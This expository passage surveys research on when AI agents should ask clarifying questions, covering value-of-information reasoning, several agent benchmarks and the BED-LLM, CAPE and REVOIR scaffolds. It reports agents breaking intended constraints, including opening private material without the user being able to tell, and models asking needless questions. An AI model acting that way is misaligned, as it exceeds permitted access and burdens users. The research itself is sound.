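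| Evidence so far | Belief in "price-minded" | Value of asking: wrong flight worth 0 | Value of asking: easy exchange | Value of asking: non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| one cheap choice | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| two cheap choices | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.2, the assistant should never ask when the ticket is easy to exchange, and should ask in all three rows when it is non-refundable. If one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, the assistant should book it without asking, even if it has no idea which kind of traveller it is serving, because no answer could change the booking.

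If an assistant asks clarifying questions in a third of its conversations, that rate alone can't show whether it is weighing the benefits of asking against the drawbacks or following a fixed habit. A Bayesian assistant that weighs them would ask more often when the request is more ambiguous or a mistake would be more serious, and less often when the user is harder to interrupt. It wouldn't ask at all when every interpretation calls for the same action. A fixed habit would not produce these changes. A tester can look for them without knowing exactly how the model values each outcome, because only their direction matters.

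### How often agents ask

Much of the recent evidence comes from agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same standard, stated in words, and counts interruption, delay and lost trust as the downsides of asking.

The original, complete requests came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tasks with many connected tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each, such as the name of a file or the calculation to perform, which produced 285 incomplete requests. The agents could ask questions of a user simulator that knew the original request. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent asked at least one question.

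| Model | Connected tools | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. Another language model judged the runs in which an agent asked at least one question. It found too much questioning in 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs and 8 to 12 per cent of the Gemini models', and too little in 21 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 27 to 31 per cent of the Gemini models'. The difference in too little questioning is small partly because these runs exclude those where an agent should have asked but never did.

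Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much a question burdens the user. In the software tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 69 per cent at least once in three attempts when it could not ask questions, and 91 per cent when it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and solved 79 per cent whether or not it could ask. With the connected tools, being able to ask raised both models' scores by 32 percentage points, but Sonnet asked far fewer questions.

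Pu and colleagues also divide each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 has the lowest average improvement per question in two of the three benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that it asks too much. A model that asks only its most valuable question will have a higher average than one that also asks less valuable questions that are still worth asking. Judging whether a model asks too much requires comparing each question's value with its burden on the user, which the study did not quantify.

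The instructions for these agents also said that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask the user for it. GPT-5.2's high rate may be partly due to these instructions, which also make Gemini 3 Flash's rate of zero in the software tasks more surprising.

### Responding to cost and ambiguity

The best evidence that a model adjusts how many questions it asks comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of three descriptions of the user, then ran it three times on each of 100 tasks with connected tools. It asked 266 questions when told the user was a supervisor waiting beside it to answer, 241 when told the user was working on other things but available, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive.

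The number of questions also depended on how much the missing information mattered. Pu and colleagues had run agents on each incomplete request beforehand and sorted the requests by the results. Some always led to failure, some led to varying outcomes, and some caused no trouble because the agents could work out what was missing. Sonnet's highest rate was 0.99 questions per run, with the supervisor on requests that always led to failure. Its lowest was 0.22, with the executive on requests that caused no trouble.

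Sonnet also seems to have dropped its less useful questions first. It asked the executive 124 questions over 300 runs, which raised the average score by 16.7 percentage points, or 0.40 of a completed task per question. It asked the supervisor 142 more questions and gained another 8.9 points, or 0.19 of a task per extra question. A user who would give up a fifth of a task to avoid an interruption should therefore prefer the way Sonnet treated the executive.

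But the descriptions included instructions about when to ask, as well as indicating how much a question would inconvenience the user. The supervisor's description included an instruction not to guess, and the executive's included one to interrupt only if the model would otherwise make a factual error. Sonnet may have been following these instructions without weighing anything. A stronger test would describe how busy the user is and let the model decide whether to ask. Pu and colleagues tried the descriptions on only one model, which is no longer current.

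### The kind of information that is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and varied what the request left out. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as writing a sales report or setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are unclear or missing.

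Huang and colleagues ran five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its prompt and carries out its actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so they estimated what an answer would have achieved from how often the same model and harness succeeded with the complete request. The last column of the table uses this estimate to give the share of avoidable failures in which the agent had asked something. A failure counts as avoidable to the extent that the same model and harness succeeded with the complete request.

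| Problem with the request | Agent asked (%) | Task finished (%) | Constraints respected (%) | Avoidable failures with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal unclear | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 12.7 |
| goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 37.0 |
| context unclear | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 13.2 |
| context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 16.5 |
| constraints unclear | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 7.0 |
| constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

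Agents asked most often when the request gave no goal, as when it named a file but not what to do with it. Even then, they asked in less than a third of runs. They asked least when constraints were missing, less than a sixth as often as when the goal was missing, although the estimated benefit of asking was almost as large. Among runs in which the agent asked a question, complete information would have turned an estimated 76 per cent into successes when the goal was missing and 65 per cent when constraints were missing. The few runs in which an agent asked about constraints may not be typical, which limits this comparison.

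Agents can partly be excused for rarely asking about missing constraints, because an agent that has seen no sign of a rule may reasonably think it unlikely. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version without constraints even encouraged the agent to use any validation material that appeared useful, although opening that material counted as a violation. The requests with unclear constraints are a fairer test. In that version of the scheduling task, the agent had instructions to avoid anything that clearly contained secrets and to decide whether it needed a certain profile. Across all tasks with unclear constraints, agents asked in 5.8 per cent of runs and broke the intended rules in 53.4 per cent.

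### Asking, assuming or failing to notice

An agent that doesn't ask may have considered several interpretations of the request and chosen the most likely, or it may not have noticed that there was more than one. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations.

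To find out what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected queries from three junior researchers who rewrote their questions until they got satisfactory reports. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information that the first lacked. The missing details concerned the scope of the question in 45 per cent of these pairs, technical terms in 37 per cent and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three research benchmarks, without telling the agents that anything might be missing.

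Another language model classified each run by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the problem. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks, for runs with every applicable detail removed.

| Agent | Asked (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | Showed no sign of noticing (%) |
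|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18 | 8–33 | 55–74 |
| DR Tulu (8 billion parameters) | 0–1 | 13–51 | 48–87 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion parameters) | 1–2 | 6–18 | 80–93 |

GPT-5.4 asked more often when requests were more ambiguous. It asked in at most 1.7 per cent of runs when only the scope was missing, and in up to 9.5 per cent when only the technical terms were vague. These rates are low considering how much the missing details affected the reports. Scores for meeting the original request fell by 26 to 65 per cent when all the details were removed, depending on the agent and benchmark.

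One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But when they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease, the agent covered the same topics and kept its perfect score.

The falling scores overstate the agents' errors, because the judges compared each report with the complete question, which the agent had never seen. A broad report may be the best available response to a broad question. An agent that didn't mention the ambiguity might still have considered several meanings, though the user would have had no way to know.

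### Questions that cannot change the action

The studies so far mostly test whether agents ask when they should. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also test whether models refrain from asking when the answer would be useless. In one of their problems, a group is choosing an apartment, and the model doesn't know one comparison in the group's preferences. The model should choose an apartment if it is best either way, and ask if the best choice depends on the missing comparison. If no apartment meets the requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

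Li and colleagues built 4,320 problems of this kind about apartments, meeting times, allocating objects and matching pairs. Each problem is paired with another that has the same source of difficulty, such as an unknown preference, but the model needs to ask or change a requirement in only one of the two. A model that asks whenever it sees something missing will get one problem in each pair wrong. A program works out the correct decision for each problem.

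GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 per cent of the problems, but got both members right in only 85.6 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 wrong decisions, 303 were on problems where it should have acted immediately. It got 14 per cent of those problems wrong, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the problems that needed intervention. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on problems where it should have acted.

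Many of these errors disappeared when Li and colleagues described the required answer more precisely. On a subset of 2,160 problems, a detailed description of what each type of answer must contain raised Sonnet's accuracy from 85.7 to 90.6 per cent. Also asking for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 94.2 per cent. The same two changes raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6 to 94.6 and then to 97.6 per cent.

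Calculating the value of information mostly involves finding the best action under each possible preference. If the best action is the same under all of them, the user's answer has no value. The improvement suggests that some unnecessary questions came from skipping this step rather than from a considered preference for caution. In REVOIR, another study of clarifying questions, more reasoning effort also led to fewer questions, but this is an improvement only if the model drops the useless ones.

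The decision rule in these problems is stricter than a Bayesian's because it requires a question whenever no single action suits every possible preference, even if one preference is far more probable than the others. A Bayesian who was 99 per cent sure of the user's preference would often act without asking. The problems are a good test of whether models recognise a useless question, but not of whether they can weigh a moderately useful one against the drawbacks of asking.

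The models' errors here are the opposite of those in *AM-Bench* and the deep-research study, where agents mostly asked too little. This is probably because missing information is easier to notice in the puzzles, which point out the uncertainty and offer asking as one of a few possible responses. In the agent tasks, the agent has to discover that a detail is missing while doing plenty of other work.

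A result from Pu and colleagues supports this explanation. In a test on office tasks with no user to ask, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30 per cent of requests when a detail was deleted, but 19 per cent when the detail was replaced with vague words such as "the file". They suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas agents may notice an obvious gap. If so, models ask when they see signs that something is missing, and those signs are only loosely related to how valuable the answer would be.

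### Habits that come from the software

In *AM-Bench*, the average rate at which agents asked varied more between harnesses, the software surrounding the model, than between models, but almost all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points between harnesses and 3.9 between models. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. When Huang and colleagues excluded NullClaw, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models.

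The effect of the harness also depended on the model. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3 per cent of runs in NullClaw but in only 3.0 per cent in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4 per cent of runs) than in NullClaw (10.5 per cent).

The tasks and the missing information were the same in every harness, so the answers should have been worth roughly the same. A harness can legitimately change the decision to ask somewhat, for example by giving the model a better view of the available files or by indicating that no user is present. It is hard to see how such differences could justify a rate of 47 per cent in one harness and 3 per cent in another. For the DeepSeek model at least, the decision to ask seems to depend heavily on how the harness presents the task. A company that chooses a model for its good judgement about questions could lose that advantage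 by changing the harness.

### Questions in real use

Benchmarks probably contain far more incomplete requests than everyday work does, so how often assistants ask questions on them doesn't show how often they ask in practice. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of people using chat assistants with conversations between people. The assistants were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations that lacked a shared understanding early on were more likely to break down later.

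The assistants asked less often than people did, but this does not show that they asked too little. A person who misunderstands a request may waste an afternoon, while a chat assistant can replace a bad draft in seconds, so the best rate of asking could be lower for assistants. The logs also come from older assistants.

Coding agents work longer before the user sees a result. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more often as tasks became more complex, as one would expect if complex tasks leave more questions unsettled and mistakes in them take longer to fix.

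These figures show that a deployed agent can ask questions on its own initiative. They don't show whether it asks at the right times, because users don't notice every problem and may interrupt for reasons unrelated to a misunderstanding. The agent could be asking twice as often as users interrupt because it catches most of its own uncertainties, or because users miss many of its mistakes.

### The case for guessing

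People who defend guessing point out that users dislike being questioned and can correct a wrong result. Under the formula, guessing is better when corrections are easy. In the flight example, if exchanging the ticket is easy, this holds even when the assistant knows nothing about the traveller. There is also direct evidence that many questions are unnecessary. Pu and colleagues included 20 tasks where agents had connected tools and could work out the missing information, and the five models solved 90 to 100 per cent of these without asking.

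A guess can also give the assistant some of the information that a question would. When an assistant shows a draft, the user's reaction is evidence about θ, and people often find it easier to react to a draft than to describe what they want. The junior researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues added missing details after reading a report that disappointed them. Some had left out technical terms, and a user who doesn't know the right term might not be able to answer reliably if the agent asked for it.

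The defence depends on the user noticing the mistake. Suppose a traveller can exchange a wrong ticket at a loss of 0.3 but spots the error only half the time. A wrong booking is then worth 0.35 on average instead of 0.7. With no evidence about the traveller, the value of asking rises from 0.15 to 0.33. This exceeds the 0.2 burden of asking, so the assistant should now ask.

Mistakes can be very hard to spot. When Wen and colleagues made the questions vague, the citations in the deep-research reports still supported their claims about as well as before, so a report on the wrong subject could look just as trustworthy. In one *AM-Bench* task, the larger DeepSeek model produced exactly the same report whether or not it had opened private material, so a user who checked only the report could not have known. Even a user who found out could not undo the agent's access to that material.

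Stating an assumption makes a wrong guess easier to notice and takes the user little effort. But Wen and colleagues found that in three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the ambiguity. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the larger loss. Agents may be more likely to mention an ambiguity when it is severe, and severe ambiguities are harder to resolve correctly. The scores also measure the report before the user can object, so they leave out the main benefit of stating the assumption. The results do show that an agent can recognise a serious ambiguity and still go ahead with a long report that the user may have to reject.

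Guessing is therefore sensible for a quick draft and a poor policy when a mistake would be hidden or permanent. An assistant that weighs the consequences of a mistake would treat these cases differently, but none of the four benchmark studies varies the stakes while keeping everything else the same. The flight example could be adapted to do this. Two assistants could see the same traveller choose cheap flights twice, and asking would be equally inconvenient in both cases, but one ticket would be easy to exchange and the other non-refundable. A Bayesian assistant that weighs the consequences would book the exchangeable ticket immediately and ask before buying the non-refundable one, while an assistant with a fixed habit would ask equally often in both cases.

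## Attaching an explicit posterior to a language model

An assistant has to work out how much the user's answer to a question is worth before it can treat an exchangeable ticket differently from a non-refundable one. Language models rarely do this unprompted, but a programmer can write a separate program, called a scaffold, to do the calculation. The language model proposes guesses about what the user wants and questions that might show which guess is right. The scaffold keeps a probability for each guess, scores the questions and decides what to do next. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works with an off-the-shelf model.

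### Measuring questions in bits

A scaffold needs a score for comparing questions. Many use expected information gain (EIG), which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work on experiments in the 1950s:

EIG = H(θ) − Σ_y P(y) · H(θ | y).

Here y is a possible answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ_θ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ). Entropy is 0 bits when the assistant is certain of θ and 1 bit when there are two equally likely possibilities. EIG is the average number of bits of uncertainty that the answer removes. An assistant can calculate EIG before it asks, whereas calculating the information gain that Qiu and colleagues measured in the flight test requires knowing the user's true preference.

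Suppose the flight assistant can ask whether a traveller cares more about price or time, and expects a reliable answer. The table compares the question's EIG with its value of information, using the utilities from the earlier example.

| Evidence so far | Belief in "price-minded" | EIG (bits) | Value of asking, no meeting | Value of asking, meeting at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
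| one cheap choice | 0.73 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| two cheap choices | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Expected information gain (EIG) is the same with or without a meeting, because its formula contains no utilities. When a meeting is at stake, the first cheap choice lowers the question's EIG but makes the question more valuable.

EIG can also favour a useless question. If half of all travellers want a meal on board, asking about meals yields one bit, nearly twice the 0.54 bits from asking about price and time after two cheap choices. But if no flight on offer serves meals, the answer can't change the booking, so the question has no value. EIG is a reasonable substitute for value when the task is to find θ, or when the assistant can't yet tell which decisions the answer will affect.

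The same problem arises when developers choose which pairs of responses people should compare to train a reward model. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) point out that methods for reducing overall uncertainty can waste comparisons on pairs whose winner is already clear. They propose methods that also account for how close each pair is to a tie, since another comparison is more likely to change the predicted winner of a close pair.

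### Keeping guesses consistent with the answers

The simplest way to have a language model find out what someone wants is to tell it to ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced this as generative active task elicitation, in which the model's questions and the person's answers are free-form. This approach sometimes captured people's preferences more accurately, and with less effort from them, than older methods did. The paper left explicit measures of uncertainty to future work.

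Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis took up that task later in 2023, in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*. Handa, Gal and colleagues followed with OPEN, in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). Both systems choose questions by how much the answers should reduce uncertainty.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found a weakness in the method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues and several like it. These methods assume that θ completely determines the user's answer. An equivalent formula for EIG shows why this matters:

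EIG = H(y) − Σ_θ P(θ) · H(y | θ).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain, on average, if the assistant knew θ. When θ determines the answer, the second term is zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the danger with 20 Questions. In the example, the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The numbers are invented.

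| Candidate question | Unpredictability of the answer | Unpredictability if the target were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal reveals almost nothing about who the target is, because even someone who knew his identity would have to guess his taste in metal. A method that used only the first column of numbers would still rate this question almost as highly as the one about Europe.

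BED-LLM, whose name stands for Bayesian experimental design with language models, repeats five steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes a varied batch of hypotheses about θ.
2. It checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. The program discards any hypothesis that makes one of those answers too improbable and gives the rest equal probability.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
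4. For each question, the model gives the probability of every answer under every hypothesis, and the program calculates the EIG.
5. The program asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the conversation.

The second step is there because even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. It also settled on a few hypotheses too soon, and both problems got worse as the conversation went on.

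Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 20 Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. Another language model, which knew the target, answered the questions. They also changed one part of the method at a time. The averages below come from their published results and cover all six models and all three sets of targets.

| Method | Target found after 20 questions (%) |
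|---|---|
| Full BED-LLM | 70.7 |
| Choose the question with the least predictable answer | 57.6 |
| Estimate hypotheses from answers instead of answers from hypotheses | 42.2 |
| Let the model pick from the candidate questions | 38.6 |
| Keep hypotheses that contradict earlier answers | 26.8 |
| No scaffold, but reasoning before each question | 39.5 |
| No scaffold | 30.3 |

Filtering the hypotheses mattered most. Without it, the program still maximised EIG but did slightly worse than a model with no scaffold. Calculating the best question doesn't help if it starts from a belief that doesn't reflect what the user has already said. The filter also improves the final guess, so part of the gain from BED-LLM may not come from better questions.

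The third row suggests the kind of incoherence seen in the forecasting and medical studies. A coherent agent would get the same joint probabilities whether it started with the probability of each target and estimated the answers given that target, or started with the probability of each answer and estimated the targets given that answer. The two routes give different results in a language model, and the first worked much better. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty is more trustworthy over a few short answers than over a vast range of possible targets.

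These models were not trained to reason at length. Reasoning made newer models much more consistent in Filbry and colleagues' version of the game, so a filter might help those models less.

The advantage was also smaller when θ was a taste instead of a name. In a second test, each of 200 simulated users had a paragraph describing their taste in films. The assistant asked each user five questions and recommended ten films, which the user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than the unaided model's, most clearly when the assistant and the user were different kinds of model. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve on the unaided model. Questions about tastes are more likely than questions about identities to get answers that are hard to predict but uninformative.

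### A prior learned from other users

BED-LLM uses a language model to generate guesses about what people might want. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) instead learn this from data about other users in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. They consider requests that are clear but that different people want answered differently. A physical therapist who asks about lower back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient may want simple advice. Each task has 15 possible criteria, such as tone or level of detail, and a typical user cares about two to four of them.

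Their system, CAPE, fits a statistical model to complete preference profiles from many users. The model learns which preferences go together and summarises each user with a hidden variable z, which in one version is a type of user. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its belief about z by Bayes' rule, which changes its predictions for the other criteria. For instance, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises the probability that they want formal definitions and may ask about those next. CAPE picks either the question expected to reveal most about z or the one whose answer is least certain, depending on which rule worked better in preliminary tests. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

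Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users in four subjects, with 100 problems per subject and 50 users per problem. They held out a fifth of the problems for testing. They scaled the scores so that a response written with no information about the user's preferences gets 0 and one written with the user's true profile gets 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
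|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE has about 12,000 parameters and the trained language model has 8 billion, but CAPE did better in every subject. It also adapted its questions more to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE's next question differed 39 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 28 per cent for the trained model, which asked everyone the same questions in mathematics.

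But most of CAPE's score comes from its prior. A baseline that asks nothing and assumes everyone has average preferences scores 75.5 on average, and CAPE's five questions add only about 5 points. Choosing the questions well contributes little of that gain, since five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones. The prompted Llama model had no data about other users, so its low scores do not show that it reasoned badly from the answers it got. CAPE's advantage over it shows how much a good prior helps, as the flight test did with real travellers.

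A developer can use CAPE only where such data exist and someone has already listed the relevant criteria. CAPE can't ask about anything outside that list.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

BED-LLM and CAPE choose which question to ask, but they do not weigh asking against acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a scaffold that weighs the two. REVOIR plays a "conversational assistance game", whose state includes the conversation as well as the outside world. The players take turns, and their actions include requests, questions, answers and corrections. θ is a description in ordinary language. The shared reward is how well the final result suits θ, minus the burden the messages place on the user.

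In one version of the game, the assistant's first answer or action ends the conversation, while in the other the user can reject it and send a correction. REVOIR fixes a user model in advance, which turns the game into the kind of planning problem described earlier. Solving that problem exactly is infeasible when θ and the messages are free text, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

The program first computes a belief about what the user means. On the ambiguous questions described below, the language model proposes five hypotheses and rates how well each fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. The program then divides each rating by the sum of all five to get a weight. If there were only two hypotheses, rated 8 and 3, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

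Next, REVOIR estimates the value of acting immediately. The language model drafts a response and rates how well it would satisfy the user under each hypothesis. The program averages these ratings using the hypotheses' weights and subtracts the burden of reading the response. If the user can send corrections, the model also predicts the correction the user would send under each hypothesis, then drafts and rates a second response. The program multiplies the value of this second response by the chance that the user will need it, which it takes to be 1 minus the largest weight.

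To estimate the value of asking, the language model proposes five questions and simulates the answer to each under every hypothesis. For each simulated answer, REVOIR updates the hypotheses' weights, drafts a response and rates it. It averages the ratings for each question and subtracts the burden of reading and answering it. REVOIR asks the best question if it scores higher than acting immediately, and otherwise acts.

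In the earlier example, the right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question always reduces utility by 0.2. If REVOIR assigns a probability of 0.73 to "price-minded" and the booking is final, it should ask, because asking has an expected utility of 0.80 and booking the cheap flight has one of 0.73. If the traveller instead sees the booking before paying and can correct it at a loss of 0.1, REVOIR should propose the cheap flight without asking. The expected utility of proposing it is 0.73 + 0.27 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.97, because the traveller has to correct the booking only when the guess is wrong.

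Expected information gain (EIG) is a special case of this method. If the program scores each outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gives to θ, and applies no other penalties, then the advantage of asking over acting equals the EIG. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this to build a close comparison, REIGN, which works like REVOIR but optimizes for information instead of good outcomes.

### Ambiguous questions

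The first test used questions with several legitimate answers. For example, the answer to "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or a remake. A simulated user was given the intended meaning, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested. For REVOIR and REIGN, messages carried no penalty up to 100 words from the assistant and 50 from the user.

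| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

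The ordinary agent uses ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a thought before each action. For this small model, REVOIR's answers were no better than the ordinary agent's, but REVOIR interrupted the user about half as often. With two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than the ordinary agent when the first answer was final. REIGN came close to REVOIR's scores but asked more questions, as expected of a system that keeps collecting information after further information stops being useful.

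REVOIR also adjusted sensibly when the user could send corrections. With Llama 3.1 8B, it asked about half as many questions as when its first answer was final. Even counting the corrections, it needed less input from the user at six of the seven word limits tested, while the other methods needed more.

Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. REVOIR scored higher using the same model with reasoning switched off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the model uses its extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

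Asking fewer questions can be sensible if one answer covers every meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replied to the question about Santa with a list of actors from several versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers outscored every method that asked questions. The scoring favoured this strategy because it did not penalise length. Covering every meaning suits trivia, where an extra line does little harm, but not tasks such as booking a flight, where the assistant has to choose one option.

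### Cooking for a particular person

The second test, ADAPT, put the assistant in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to complete tasks such as making an omelette while respecting preferences it had not been told, like using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Every agent in the table used Llama 3.1 70B. Familiar users are those whose profiles the benchmark makes available for training or as examples.

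| Agent | Preferences satisfied, familiar users (%) | Preferences satisfied, new users (%) | Questions per task, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary agent | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.2 |
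| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Told the user's preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR's best version satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 43 to 44 per cent for a fine-tuned agent that asked almost five times as many questions. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before starting work, while the other agents could also ask during the work.

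The 59 per cent came from a condition in which the prompt contained the true profiles of all the familiar users, including the one REVOIR was serving. The 56 per cent for new users is therefore a better guide to how well REVOIR learns about a stranger. Without any example profiles, it satisfied about 50 per cent, still more than the fine-tuned agent.

REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its belief. One version gave a probability to each of six complete profiles and, without examples, did no better than an ordinary agent. The better version kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil". One answer could then change the relevant probability without REVOIR having to find a profile that fitted everything the user had said. As in 20 Questions, a rule for choosing questions helped only when the belief it relied on was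 good.

Part of this improvement may come from a difference in the prompts. The prompt for separate preferences listed categories for the model to consider, including drinks, side dishes, seasoning and portion size. The prompt for whole profiles mentioned only preparation, ingredients and serving style. The first list gave the model useful, human-supplied prior knowledge about what people tend to care about at breakfast.

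REVOIR also seems to have stopped asking too early. Satisfying every preference earned a reward of 1, and each question reduced the reward by only 0.0005, yet REVOIR asked only about two questions. With new users, the agent that knew the user's preferences did about 10 percentage points better than REVOIR. REVOIR may have underestimated the value of further answers, or Llama may have been unable to use them when planning the meal. The agent that always asked satisfied only half of the preferences, even with answers to 22 questions.

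### What the gains show

The scaffold was made from the models' own judgements, so the gains are evidence that the unaided models were not inferring and choosing as well as their knowledge allowed. GPT-4o, for example, could usually tell whether a particular celebrity fitted an earlier answer, but until a program made it check, it kept proposing celebrities who did not.

Some of the gain could come from more computation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by running the ordinary agent on Llama 3.1 8B many times, taking a majority vote on whether to ask, and selecting the best result. When the first answer was final, 20 runs scored 0.564, slightly above REVOIR's best of 0.553, but used more than three times as many tokens. REVOIR was therefore more efficient in this setting, but the ordinary agent could match its score with enough runs.

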